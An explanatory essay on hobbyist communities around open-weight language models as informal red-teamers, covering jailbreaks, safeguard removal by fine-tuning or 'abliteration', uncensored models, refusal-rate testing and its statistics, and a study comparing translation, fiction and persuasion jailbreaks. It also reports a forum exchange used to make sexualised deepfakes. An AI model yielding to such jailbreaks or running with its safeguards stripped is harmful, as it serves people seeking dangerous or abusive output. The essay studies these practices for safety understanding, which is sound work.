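# Hobbyist communities as informal red-teamers of open-weight AI models

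## What would it mean for hobbyists to red-team an open model?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, consists mostly of billions of numbers called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them until the model produces sensible text in reply to almost any input. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the model only through an app or a programming interface. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Examples include Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3, DeepSeek V4 and Google's Gemma 4.

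Hobbyists who use open-weight models meet on forums such as r/LocalLLaMA, a section of Reddit, in groups that collect ways past a model's refusals, and in communities that write fiction or role-play with a model. They try new models soon after release and publicly describe what goes wrong. AI companies pay staff and contractors to do something similar, called red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model fail so that its weaknesses become known. The hobbyists might be doing useful safety work for free, or they might mostly be finding weaknesses that nobody fixes. How useful their work is depends more on what happens after they find a flaw than on how many flaws they find.

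### What a download allows

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that "open-weight" does not mean the same as "open source". Most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data, so a hobbyist who downloads a model usually has no record of how it was made. Even so, hobbyists can do many things with their own copy of a model that they could not do through a hosted service.

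The simplest of these freedoms is running the model offline. A local model is an open-weight model that runs on the user's own hardware. It needs no account or connection, and nothing the user types has to leave the machine. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments from r/LocalLLaMA and found that members valued privacy, control, and a model that does not change when a company updates it. Members also discussed cost. One estimated that processing eight billion tokens (fragments of words) at home had used $20 of electricity, compared with $400 through the cheapest paid service. Because each extra attempt costs so little, people can try the same thing a hundred times, which is useful for probing a model. The drawback is that the developer sees none of this. A company that hosts its own model can monitor traffic for signs of trouble, but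 it learns of problems with a local model only if someone reports them.

Many models are too big for a home computer in their original form. Hobbyists get round this by quantization, which means storing the weights at lower precision so that the model fits on consumer hardware. The smaller of the two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI published in August 2025, has 20.9 billion parameters, which would fill about 42 gigabytes at the common 16 bits each. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), storing most of the parameters at 4.25 bits lets the model run on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI did this rounding itself and included it in the later stages of training. For many other models, volunteers do the rounding afterwards, so two people arguing online about the same model may be running different files. Lee and colleagues found that volunteers often publish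 these versions without any standard check of their quality.

Owners can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on new data, for instance to improve its performance in a minority language or to give it a literary style. (The resulting model is also called a fine-tune.) They can use software to record and alter the model's internal numerical states while it generates an answer. They don't need the developer's permission for any of this, and the developer has no reliable way to find out that it happens.

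### Safeguards, and two ways of defeating them

After its first round of training, a model will continue more or less any text, harmful or not, so developers train it to behave in ways that prevent harm. The main safeguard of this kind is refusal, which means declining to answer a request. For gpt-oss, OpenAI first filtered harmful material, especially hazardous biology, out of the training text, and later taught the models to refuse a wide range of requests, even when users try to get around the refusals. Companies that host their models usually add outer defences, such as filters that screen requests and answers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that anyone who has the weights can trivially switch such filters off. On a local model, then, the only dependable defence is whatever training has put into the weights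 or kept out of them, and even that has limits.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer what it would normally refuse. It doesn't change the weights, so the next user gets the same refusals. Safeguard removal changes the weights, by fine-tuning or by more direct editing (hobbyists call one family of methods "abliteration"), so that the model no longer refuses. Anyone who copies the altered file gets the altered model. Hobbyists call a model "uncensored" if someone has deliberately removed or weakened its safeguards.

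A new jailbreak is a more valuable finding than a successful removal of safeguards when it exposes a gap in the training that nobody at the developer knew of. A removal mostly confirms what everyone already believes. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and OpenAI said when it released gpt-oss that determined attackers could do this. A removal is informative mainly when it is much cheaper or more thorough than people expected.

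### The argument from many eyes

The hopeful view of hobbyist probing comes from open-source software, where anyone may read the code. Eric Raymond, a programmer who wanted to know how volunteers had built the Linux operating system, summed it up in *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of his essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." More exactly, he argued that with enough testers and co-developers, somebody will quickly pin down almost any problem, and the fix will be obvious to somebody. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, told Raymond that the person who finds a problem is usually not the one who sees how to fix it, and that finding it is the bigger challenge.

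Raymond's explanation relies on more than the number of eyes. His volunteers selected themselves by caring enough to use the software, learning how it worked, and offering a plausible fix. They hardly needed to coordinate with one another, but they did need to communicate with a coordinating developer who could change the official code. Torvalds also released corrections quickly, in the early days sometimes more than once a day. So more eyes add little unless people look, understand what they see, and tell someone who can act, and unless the repair then reaches users.

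Supporters of openness have carried the argument over to AI. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites scholarship according to which openness brings bias and security flaws to light, and gets them patched, sooner. Bengio and colleagues are more guarded. Publishing the weights widens the pool of people who can test a model, they write, which makes it more likely that someone will identify harmful flaws but does not guarantee it. Their claim is about discovery. The stronger one is about repair too, and for that to hold, a finding has to travel the whole length of a chain:

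1. Somebody notices a flaw.
2. Somebody confirms it.
3. Somebody reports it to a person able to act.
4. That person repairs it.
5. The repair reaches the copies in use.

The second step, confirming a flaw, is easy to underrate. It requires showing that the flaw recurs and that it comes from the model rather than from a poor quantization or a wrong chat template. A chat template is the file that turns a conversation into the exact text format the model saw in training. OpenAI describes correct use of that format as critical to getting the best performance from its gpt-oss models. A forum post that thousands of people read completes the first step and possibly the second, but it completes the third only if a reader can do something about the flaw.

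### A bug has an address

Most of the difficulty comes at the last step, when a developer tries to repair the fault. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) compares the repair of software with the repair of language models and finds little in common. A typical software patch changes a few lines, and app stores and automatic updaters deliver it to users. A model's behaviour arises from billions of interacting numbers, and nobody can yet trace clearly how they produce it. A developer can train the model a little further to suppress a fault, but this is unreliable and sometimes only hides the fault better. Zingg and colleagues conclude that only retraining from scratch is certain to remove a fault, and that costs far too much to do for every discovery. Certainty is a demanding standard, though, and a developer may well settle for a repair that makes a failure rarer.

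The repair then has to reach the model's users. Casper and colleagues describe two cases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It can't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its open-weight models, which people download more than three million times a month. OpenAI can publish a better version and hope that users switch, but the old copies will still work.

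Whether users switch to a repaired model depends on what the repair does for them. An ordinary security patch protects the person who installs it, but a safety update to a model often removes an ability, as *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) argues, so users who want that ability have a reason to keep the old version and even to keep quiet about the flaw. Zingg and colleagues add that the victim of a jailbreak may never have used the model. A person who wants a model's help with a weapon will not install the repair, and well-meaning users who do install it don't make anyone else safer.

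This argument is strong for refusals and weaker for much else that hobbyists notice. A good part of what surrounds a model is ordinary code, such as the programs that load and run it, and reporting a fault in that code can lead to a patch. Zingg and colleagues accept that the many-eyes principle applies to the code used to build and serve a model. Users also have good reason to update when a fault annoys them, such as a model breaking off in mid-sentence. Enthusiasts change models quickly, too. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research by Choksi and others in which users moved on whenever a newer model did better. An old flaw can therefore disappear among enthusiasts without anyone repairing it, although somebody who wants the flaw can keep the old file.

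### Red-teaming and its neighbours

The term "red team" comes from war games. In the tabletop exercise that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). American military planners began using the colours during the Cold War, and computer security specialists later borrowed the practice. In each setting, the red team plays the attacker on behalf of the defenders.

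The term "red-teaming" is still loosely defined in AI. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as a structured testing effort to find flaws, "often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers". *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the research literature and six exercises, most of them by AI companies. It found no agreement on the purpose of red-teaming, what exactly testers should examine, the setting, or the decisions that should follow. Automated methods have since blurred the line between red-teaming and routine safety benchmarks, a complaint that *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) discusses.

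A strict reading of the NIST definition excludes most hobbyists, because they work at home, without a fixed plan or the developer's involvement. But the word "often" in the definition allows for exceptions. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023), an interview study of people who attack language models, most of them out of personal interest, gives a broader definition. It defines red-teaming as the semi-structured use of different techniques to deliberately produce adversarial output, and the sharing of that output with peers to benefit model development and public knowledge. It also describes red-teaming as non-malicious by nature. This definition includes amateurs but still requires a purpose, some method, and a use for the result.

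Those requirements separate red-teaming from activities that look similar on screen. Suppose that a model, deep into a roleplay, begins to encourage the user to hurt themselves. A red-teamer reproduces the failure, varies the conversation to see what triggers it, notes the model version, and passes all this on to people who can use it. Someone who finds the failure grotesque, laughs and carries on is playing. Someone who posts that the model is rubbish and asks for a better one is making a customer's complaint, which may not explain how to reproduce the failure. Someone who uses the behaviour against a vulnerable person is misusing the model. A player who enjoys the episode but records it carefully has started red-teaming, and a complaint with a reproducible example serves the same purpose.

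Publishing an uncensored model is a borderline case of red-teaming. The people who do it act deliberately, often methodically, and they share the result, but they share it as a product for users who want a model that doesn't refuse. Majumdar and colleagues would presumably not count this, since they call red-teaming "merely a performative exercise" when no process turns findings into improvements. That test would also exclude much honest probing by hobbyists, which seems too harsh. They wrote for organisations that test systems under their own control, whereas a hobbyist cannot make a company retrain a model. A fairer test is whether a finding reaches, in usable form, someone who can act on it. Acting on it is then the responsibility of the developer and everyone else who has a copy of the model.

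## Who takes part, and why do they probe models?

Whether a finding reaches someone who can act on it depends partly on what the finder wanted. People whose software keeps crashing have good reason to tell its author, but someone who has finally got a model to write a scene it kept refusing has little reason to tell the developer, who might block the workaround. Both kinds of user may post on the same forum, and sometimes one person has both motives.

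### The groups and where they overlap

The largest and least defined group is the generalists of r/LocalLLaMA, whom Lee and colleagues describe as a mixture of casual users, enthusiasts and people who work in the industry. They download a new model, try it on their own tasks and post what they think of it. Some insiders take these opinions seriously. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that he pretty much trusted only two evaluations of language models: Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, and the comments section of r/LocalLLaMA.

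Fine-tuners and model mergers turn released models into new ones. Mergers combine the weights of several fine-tunes into one model, which takes far less computing power than fine-tuning. Hobbyists sometimes do this work together. Lee and colleagues describe one member who published a fine-tune called WizardVicunaLM and its method, but could not afford to train larger versions. Other members donated computing power and trained models of 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters.

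Repackagers make the quantized versions that home users need, and some take requests. They depend on the tool builders, who write the programs that load and run the files. The best known is llama.cpp. According to *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026), Georgi Gerganov started it in March 2023 to run Meta's first LLaMA models on the processors and memory that most people already own. Popular programs such as Ollama and LM Studio now build on it. It is no longer purely a volunteer effort. Independent developers now work alongside contributors with ties to 47 model makers and eight hardware makers.

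Jailbreakers put much of their effort into hosted chatbots, probably because downloading a version without safeguards is easier than jailbreaking a local model. Roleplayers hold long conversations with invented characters. They want characters who stay consistent, and many also want horror or sex that a stock model refuses to write.

People move between these groups easily. A roleplayer who dislikes a model's prose may fine-tune it, ask a repackager for a smaller version and then complain to a tool builder when it won't load. Hobby and paid work also overlap. Lee and colleagues found that many members sold custom systems or fine-tuned models to businesses. In *Do you own local AI hardware?*, a November 2026 discussion on TLDR Community, jgarr listed five machines and graphics cards, while another participant was building a local system for a client who had not yet agreed to buy the hardware.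 "Hobbyist" is therefore a loose label for someone who probes a model without an assignment from its developer, whatever they do for a living.

### How many people there are

Membership figures for the forums are large and not very reliable. TokenFeed, a news digest, reports in an undated item that r/LocalLLaMA has passed 500,000 members. The Hive Index's *About r/LocalLLM*, also undated, lists about 279,000 members for that similar forum, roughly 182,000 of whom had joined within a year. *Mods react as Reddit kicks some of them out again* reported that Reddit decided to replace subscriber counts with weekly visitor counts, so newer totals will be hard to compare with these.

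Most members probably never post. Lee and colleagues collected 23 months of data from r/LocalLLaMA, in which 61,408 accounts left a comment. In the busy threads they examined more closely, the median commenter commented once. The group that regularly tests models and writes up the results must be much smaller than the membership, though nobody seems to have counted it.

Growth has also made good findings easier to miss. The moderators of r/LocalLLaMA have been fighting spam and self-promotion, with some success according to AI-Radar's *A Cleaner Environment for On-Premise LLMs*. They use software to remove offending posts immediately and require a minimum of karma, Reddit's score for how well other users have received someone's contributions. This requirement can also shut out a newcomer who has found a real flaw. By August 2026, a member was complaining that machine-written "slop posts"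 had taken over again, according to 0dev's *Reddit Users Complain About Low-Quality AI Posts in r/LocalLLaMA Subreddit*. Findings can also be lost after they are shared. TokenFeed says that a former moderator deleted the community's previous official server on Discord, a chat platform, presumably along with whatever members had worked out there.

### What members of r/LocalLLaMA care about

The study by Lee and colleagues is the most detailed account of this community's motives. They collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments made between 10 March 2023 and 30 January 2025. That was too much to read, so they used topic modelling, in which software groups texts with similar content. From the resulting 56 topics, they chose 23 that were relevant to their questions about what members mean by openness, why they do or don't adopt open models, and how they solve problems together. Within those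 topics, they took the posts with the most comments and discarded any that dealt only with closed models, operating-system trouble or particular hardware, which left 134 posts. One researcher read these posts and 2,270 comments, attached codes (short labels for the idea in a passage), and discussed the coding with the rest of the team in regular meetings.

Here are some of the codes and themes, each with an example of a view it covers. Roleplay and censorship are broad themes that contain several codes, and the rest are single codes.

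| Code or theme | Count | One member's view |
|---|---|---|
| Open tool building | 219 | A local model can sort my news feed before I read it |
| Sensitive data | 89 | Running a model locally is easier than a contract under US health-privacy law |
| Regulation | 85 | "AI safety" rules would reserve good training data for big companies |
| Experimentation and learning | 46 | I want to know how AI works before it threatens my job |
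| Roleplay | 42 | Erotic roleplay has more feeling in it than pornography |
| Censorship | 34 | Blocking sexual content makes a model worse at reasoning |
| Reliability | 24 | ChatGPT's updates kept breaking my prompts |

Members' reasons for wanting control were mostly practical. One used a language model in therapy and needed it to run locally to protect patients. Another had received wildly different answers to the same prompt from one hosted service. Several said cheap experiments had drawn them into machine learning more generally. Members also admitted that installation was difficult and that open models were weaker in many languages. One calculated that an Apple laptop would have to run at full capacity for six years before it became cheaper than paying OpenAI.

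The counts in the table are not a reliable ranking of motives, because Lee and colleagues used a purposive sample, picking threads that were relevant to their questions. That is a sensible way to find out which ideas exist in a community, but it makes the counts depend heavily on which threads were picked. For example, the sample included only one of the 363 posts in the topic that the software labelled as story-writing models, so the 42 mentions of roleplay are almost no evidence of how many members roleplay. Choosing the most-discussed posts also favours subjects that people argue about, which may have inflated the count for regulation. The codes were applied to comments, not people, so one talkative member could add to a count repeatedly. In addition, Reddit's users skew young and male, and 99% of the forum's participants had no label on their account that might have shown the researchers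 who they were.

Community members objected to what they called the "paternalistic" filters of commercial models, and one compared a model limited for safety to "a dull knife that can't cut". Lee and colleagues report that members perceived a low risk of misuse. They usually argued that bad actors will exist with or without a model. Critics of regulation said large companies were using safety as a pretext to keep competitors out of the market, and cited SB-1047, a California bill whose "kill switch" requirement they thought open models could not meet. Some predicted that restrictions would drive models from trusted sites to a black market of unvetted files.

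The risk codes, however, are evenly split, with 14 instances of high perceived risk and 14 of low. This doesn't necessarily contradict the summary, because a member can worry about one kind of AI risk and not about the misuse of open weights. The codebook's only example of high perceived risk concerns companies that sell AI companions, which the commenter thought would isolate people and harvest their data. But the even split does suggest that it is too simple to say hobbyists don't believe in AI risk.

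Lee and colleagues' codebook contains no theme for probing a model for dangerous behaviour, but they didn't ask about it, so this is weak evidence that members don't do it. Their material on how members solve problems is more helpful. They counted 101 comments that shared a personal experience with a model or tool, 87 suggestions for a future release and 24 bug reports. Members challenged impressive benchmark results and pointed out where a model still failed. Two of the sampled threads dealt with security risks in GGUF, a common file format for local models, where a malicious file could harm the person who opens it. So members do look for and report flaws, at least when the flaw makes a tool worse or puts the user in danger.

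The material in this study ends in January 2025, and there is little newer evidence on local users. *Democratizing AI Development* (2025) reports an online survey of Indian software developers in which 15.1% of respondents ran models on their own hardware and 18.9% hadn't known they could. The survey provides little information about motives beyond a preference for free or cheap tools.

In *Are local LLMs worth it?*, Thomas Hegghammer (2026), an academic who studies jihadi propaganda, describes running models on his own hardware. He spent £1,500 on two used graphics cards in 2024 because he wanted lower costs, a safe way to process sensitive material and the freedom to fine-tune. By October 2026 he considered the effort "a bit of a failure". The best model he could run at a decent speed was better than any ChatGPT model from before 2025, but he never quite knew which tasks it could handle.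 He now mostly rents access to a much larger open-weight model in a data centre, for a small fraction of what the leading commercial models cost. If many enthusiasts make the same move, fewer of them will probe models on their own machines, and hosting companies will be able to see what those who rent are doing.

### The first jailbreakers

The best study of why people attack language models predates most hobbyist probing of open-weight models. Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release and before llama.cpp existed. The interviewees were attacking hosted models, mainly OpenAI's, and had no agreed name for what they were doing. Their terms included prompt engineering, red-teaming, alchemy and spellcasting.

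Most interviewees probed models in their own time because they enjoyed it. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one said. Another described wondering whether a model would do a particular thing, then spending an hour or two on trial and error. Some were also motivated by concern. One wanted to keep developers from building products that a hostile input could hijack. Another wanted to undermine the confidence of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, by showing that "when faced with a clever opponent, these things will break down immediately". There were worldlier reasons too. One interviewee hoped to be hired to do this work, and another had reached 100,000 people with a joke that ChatGPT had written in the style of Chaucer.

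People looked for flaws because they enjoyed it, but most interviewees had no system for tracking their prompts or the models' answers, and many thought that they should. They shared their findings as screenshots, and a few enthusiasts gathered these into public collections, which model developers came to use. At that stage, developers could learn a good deal by reading what people posted, without anyone filing a report.

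Inie and colleagues concluded that the activity is non-malicious, a finding that has held up less well than their others. They contacted the people who were most active in public discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. This method, called snowball sampling, tends to stay within one social circle. Eight of the 28 interviewees had doctorates, and their employers included Microsoft, Google and several universities. People who meant harm were unlikely to post under a recognisable name, be recommended by a colleague or confess on a recorded video call. Inie and colleagues acknowledge that interviewees would probably not disclose anything illegal, but reply that they were studying the open sharing of jailbreaks and that secret attacks fall outside their definition of red-teaming. That definition is fair, but it means that the study partly assumed the absence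 of malice, which the interviews could not have disproved.

Open sharing does not guarantee good intentions. One interviewee guessed that the active scene on Twitter had at most a dozen people. Three years later, r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a Reddit forum for getting round the safeguards of hosted chatbots, had more than 229,000 users, according to the technology news site PiunikaWeb (2025). *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) reports that users in one thread exchanged techniques for producing sexualised images. According to WIRED's *Google’s and OpenAI’s Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis*, someone then posted a photograph of a woman in a sari and asked others to replace her clothes with a bikini, and another user supplied the fake. Reddit removed the exchange after WIRED asked about it, and later banned the forum for breaking a different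 rule, against disrupting the site.

This exchange shows that people will use a shared technique to do harm in public, alongside others who are satisfying their curiosity. But it was only one case from a very large forum and involved hosted image tools, so it can't show that most jailbreakers are malicious or that local users behave the same way.

The December 2025 ban also changed where jailbreakers meet. PiunikaWeb reports that they began moving to Discord servers, and that X (formerly Twitter) was about to forbid attempts to override the safety controls of AI systems. Because chat servers are harder to search than a public forum, developers who used to learn about jailbreaks by reading Reddit will have more trouble finding them. Researchers will also find it harder to get a less flattering sample than the one from 2022.

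### Jailbreaking among ordinary users

Ordinary chatbot users also want to get past refusals. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) analysed answers gathered in June and July 2024 from 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least once a week. These users came from a sample of 3,270 that closely matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity. Because people can jailbreak a chatbot without knowing the word, the researchers asked whether it had ever refused a task, and then whether the user had tried to get the refused answer anyway.

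Of the 834 people with a recorded answer about refusals, 42% had encountered one, and 231 people had tried to get round a refusal, 117 of them more than once. Those 231 were about a quarter of the regular users but roughly two thirds of those who had been refused and answered the follow-up question, so ordinary people usually push back when a model refuses them.

Among those who tried, 129 wanted to explore the chatbot's limits, 121 wanted entertainment and 120 wanted a specific piece of information (people could give more than one reason). Women made up 26% of this group and 42% of the whole sample, but when Grosse and Ebert considered gender and the other traits together, none of them predicted who tried.

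These figures count attempts, whether or not they succeeded, and the definition is broad enough to include rephrasing a harmless question. One respondent was writing a book and had trouble with a gory scene. Another said that the chatbot had misunderstood the request and that "I was doing nothing wrong". Grosse and Ebert wonder whether "exploring a new technology" would be a better description than jailbreaking. Nearly all the respondents used ChatGPT, so the survey doesn't show how often people do this with local models, but it does provide a baseline. Curiosity about limits is common enough that many people will informally test any widely used open-weight model, most of them without ever having thought of it as testing.

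### Who has a reason to report?

People are more likely to report a flaw when they would benefit from its repair. Tool builders and the people who depend on their tools therefore seem to be the best reporters in these communities. They want software that keeps working, they know whom to tell, and they lose nothing when a flaw is fixed. Members who value reliability also have reason to report flaws, as do roleplayers when their complaint is that a character becomes inconsistent halfway through a story.

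Frustration with refusals gives local users less reason to probe a model or report its faults than it gives users of hosted chatbots. A hosted user who gets a foolish refusal can only look for a way round it or complain, which might persuade the company to loosen the rule. A local user can switch to an uncensored model the same evening, and the developer never learns about the problem.

Fun and curiosity lead to a lot of probing, but the fun usually ends once a trick works, and a useful report still requires the dull work of repeating the result, recording the model version and writing it up. A wish for recognition gives people a reason to publish, though a funny screenshot earns more recognition than a careful description. Concern about harm is the most direct motive for reporting, but someone who distrusts the company behind the model may prefer to embarrass it in public.

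Privacy can also limit what users report. The therapist and the scholar of jihadi propaganda chose local models so that nobody else would see their material. If a model fails badly while handling that material, they can describe the failure but can hardly share the conversation, and without it a developer may be unable to reproduce what happened.

Distrust of regulation may matter most for the most serious findings. A member of r/LocalLLaMA who believes that companies use safety as a pretext for restricting open models might hesitate to report that a model gives real help with something dangerous, because the report would support the case for restrictions. We don't know how many members would keep quiet for that reason, since neither Lee and colleagues nor Grosse and Ebert asked.

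## How do hobbyists test a model, and how far can their results be trusted?

A hobbyist's finding helps a developer only if the fault is real and lies in the model. Hobbyists have no agreed way to check this. They mostly test models at home, post the results and wait for others to challenge them.

### The first days after a release

Before anyone can judge a new model, somebody has to get it running. If its design is unusual, volunteers add support for it to programs such as llama.cpp, convert the developer's files to a format such as GGUF, and quantize them. Users then report their impressions from very different machines. At the end of 2025, for example, IQuestLab released IQuest-Coder-V1, a family of programming models. On 31 December, Narutoouz (2025), in *can you share benchmarks for all models you released*, thanked IQuestLab and asked for test results. On the discussion page of *IQuest-Coder-V1-40B-Loop-Instruct*,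 a version with 40 billion parameters, other users announced that llama.cpp could now run it and reported a speed of 8 tokens a second on an Nvidia H200, an expensive data-centre chip.

Hobbyists then run more deliberate tests, most of them home-made. For *A Software Engineering Perspective on Testing Large Language Models*, Hudson, Jit and colleagues (2024) searched 11,344 r/LocalLLaMA threads written between March 2023 and January 2024. Standard testing vocabulary appeared in only about 0.8% of them. "Unit test" came up 38 times and "adversarial attack" five times, and hardly anyone mentioned the popular testing tools. But the search would have missed anyone who tested models without using the standard terms, and when Hudson and colleagues read the relevant discussions, they found members inventing their own methods.

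One member wrote prompts on subjects of personal interest, ran each prompt through every model at several settings, and rated each answer by hand on a four-point scale. This allowed comparisons of the models overall, by subject or by setting. The design is sensible, but its main weakness is that one person did all the rating, and a rater who knows which model wrote an answer can easily favour the expected winner.

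Members also pool their tests. Lee and colleagues describe a thread in which one person compared quantized versions of a model and others added their own data, until the comparison covered versions at 8, 6, 5 and 4 bits. When commenters complained that an evaluation had left out important tests, the poster usually ran new ones or released a better model.

People who care about refusals often use a simpler method. They send a model a list of requests that a safeguarded model would probably decline, and calculate the share it answers. This share, called the compliance rate, is easy to measure but hard to interpret.

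### The leaderboard for uncensored models

Some hobbyists run their tests on hundreds of models and publish a ranking. The UGI ("uncensored general intelligence") leaderboard is the work of one person, known as DontPlanToEnd on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. In 2026, users there were still asking for tests of new models, including Qwen3.6-27B and an uncensored version of Gemma 4.

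An early version of the leaderboard had about 65 questions and tasks in five areas: activities that people frown on, internet culture, uncomfortable statistics, offensive stories and jokes, and political controversies. A model got a high UGI score only if it was willing to answer and also got its facts right. A separate willingness score out of ten ignored the facts. It measured how far the maker could push a model before it refused, departed from its instructions or added an ethical disclaimer. A model that gave accurate answers but followed each with a lecture would do well on the first measure and badly on the second. (For dangerous subjects, this difference between willingness and competence matters a great deal.)

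The maker keeps the questions private because developers and fine-tuners could otherwise train on them and raise their scores. This is a good reason, but it means nobody else can rerun the test or check whether the questions are fair. Users have to trust the maker's judgement, which affects much of the test. To measure writing style, the maker rated one story from each model, then trained a statistical model to predict those ratings from 13 text features. Another test gave each model about 300 of a person's anime ratings and asked it to predict the person's other ratings.

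The instructions given before the questions also affected the ranking. In the early version, the maker told every model to answer questions on any topic. This usually made models more willing, but a few, including Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, objected to the instruction and refused more. In *Next Leaderboard Update Plans. Open to suggestions*, a discussion on Hugging Face, the maker proposed leaving the instruction out of the main score and measuring willingness both with and without it. Either choice is reasonable, but no single ranking will suit every user, because some always give such an instruction and others never do.

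### Mistaking a broken copy for a bad model

In the same discussion, a user complained that the willingness scores didn't match their own experience. A model that seemed uncensored had scored 8.5, while one that seemed more restricted had scored a perfect 10. The maker found this hard to diagnose. The test may have had too few questions, or the two of them may have used different instructions, chat templates or settings.

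A wrong chat template is an especially confusing fault because someone who doesn't know about the template will naturally blame the model. If the template puts the wrong markers between the user's message and the model's answer, the model may ramble, ignore instructions or refuse less reliably.

Quantization can also spoil a test, but moderate quantization does less damage than people might expect. Another participant in the discussion posted these results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, on a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge called MMLU:

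| Approximate bits per weight | File size | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.43 GB | 65.2% |
| 6 | 5.73 GB | 65.1% |
| 5 | 5.00 GB | 64.9% |
| 4 | 4.30 GB | 64.6% |
| 3 | 3.53 GB | 62.9% |

The model lost 0.6 points when quantized from 8 bits to 4, and almost three times as much from 4 to 3. The participant also cited about 3,600 votes by human testers, who noticed little difference until the models got down to around 3 bits. Quantization degraded small models more than large ones. The leaderboard's maker had the impression that it hardly affected how readily models answered.

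These results come from one model and one kind of exam, so they don't show how quantization affects long conversations or difficult programming tasks. But they suggest that complaints about a 4-bit copy are worth taking seriously, while problems reported in a small model at 3 bits or below may come more from the compression than from the original model. The simplest check is to repeat the test on a less compressed copy.

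Testing a quantized copy also has an advantage, since that is what most people run. The page for *Qwopus-3.6-27B-Coder*, a community fine-tune, lists a programming score for a 5-bit version, which solved 335 of 500 tasks. According to the page, other benchmark results are pending and the model has not had a full safety evaluation.

### What five refusals in a hundred can tell you

A set of 100 test requests is a sample of everything users might ask, and another 100 would have produced different refusal counts. If model A refuses 5 of the 100 and model B refuses 9, model B looks almost twice as restrictive, but the difference may be due to which requests were chosen.

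A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true refusal rates that are reasonably compatible with the count. For small counts, statisticians often recommend the Wilson score interval. A participant in the leaderboard discussion gave a shortcut for it: add two refusals and two answers to the results, then go two standard deviations in each direction. For model A, this works as follows:

1. Five refusals in 100 become 7 in 104, or 6.7%.
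2. The standard deviation is √(0.067 × 0.933 / 104), or about 2.5 percentage points.
3. Two standard deviations either side of 6.7% gives a range from about 1.8% to 11.6%.

The full formula gives intervals of 2.2% to 11.2% for model A and 4.8% to 16.2% for model B. Intervals can overlap even when two models really do differ, so the overlap alone doesn't show whether these two do. But if both models truly refused 7% of requests, a gap of four or more refusals would appear about one time in three, so the test can't rank them.

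Giving both models the same 100 requests helps, because only the requests they treat differently matter. But if model B refused everything model A refused, plus four more requests, the difference could still be due to chance, because four coin tosses all land on the same side one time in eight. A tester who gave each model a separate set of requests would need roughly 640 per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between refusal rates of 5% and 9%.

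UGI's early willingness score rested on far fewer questions. The same participant worked out that the maker was using only 11, because every score was a multiple of ten elevenths. Scores of 10, 9.1 and 8.2 therefore meant 11, 10 and 9 successes, which the participant said were impossible to tell apart. A model with a 90% chance of passing each question would get a perfect 10 nearly a third of the time. The participant thought a 7.3, which means three failures, was low enough to count as worse than a 10, but even this is doubtful. If three failures fell at random among the 22 answers of two models, all three would belong to the same model about one time in five.

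The criticism puzzled the maker, who didn't see what there was to take a standard deviation of. Every model got the same questions, and the settings were almost deterministic, so a model usually gave the same answers when tested again. The participant replied by asking how likely a model that scored 9.1 would be to score 10 if someone else had written the test, with new questions on the same topics.

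I think the participant was right about what matters to users, though the maker had a point. The scores showed almost exactly how the models did on those 11 questions, but were a very rough guide to how they would do on other people's questions.

All of this concerns rates. To prove that a model can fail in a certain way, a hobbyist needs only one clear, repeatable example, not 640 prompts. As Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, such an example reveals a weakness but doesn't show how consistently the attack works or how much effort it takes.

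### Deciding what counts as a refusal

A bigger sample can't help if the tester miscounts. The cheapest way to count refusals is keyword matching, in which a program looks for typical phrases of refusal and treats every answer without them as compliance. In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues studied how much this choice matters. They tried eight jailbreak methods on three open-weight models, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using the same 50 harmful requests each time. They then measured success in three ways:

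- Keyword matching counted any response without a listed refusal phrase.
- A classifier, which earlier researchers had trained on human preferences between answers, gave each response a risk score.
- A larger language model, Qwen3-30B, followed written instructions to check whether the response refused, how specific it was and how convincing it was.

The last row of this table comes from a separate experiment, in which the researchers sent Llama 2 each original request 100 times without a jailbreak. A request counted as a success if the judging method accepted the response selected from its 100 attempts.

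| What the researchers tested | Keyword matching | Classifier | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak using translation | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Jailbreak using fiction | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Jailbreak using persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight jailbreaks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |
| Original requests, 100 attempts each | 100% | 80% | 50% |

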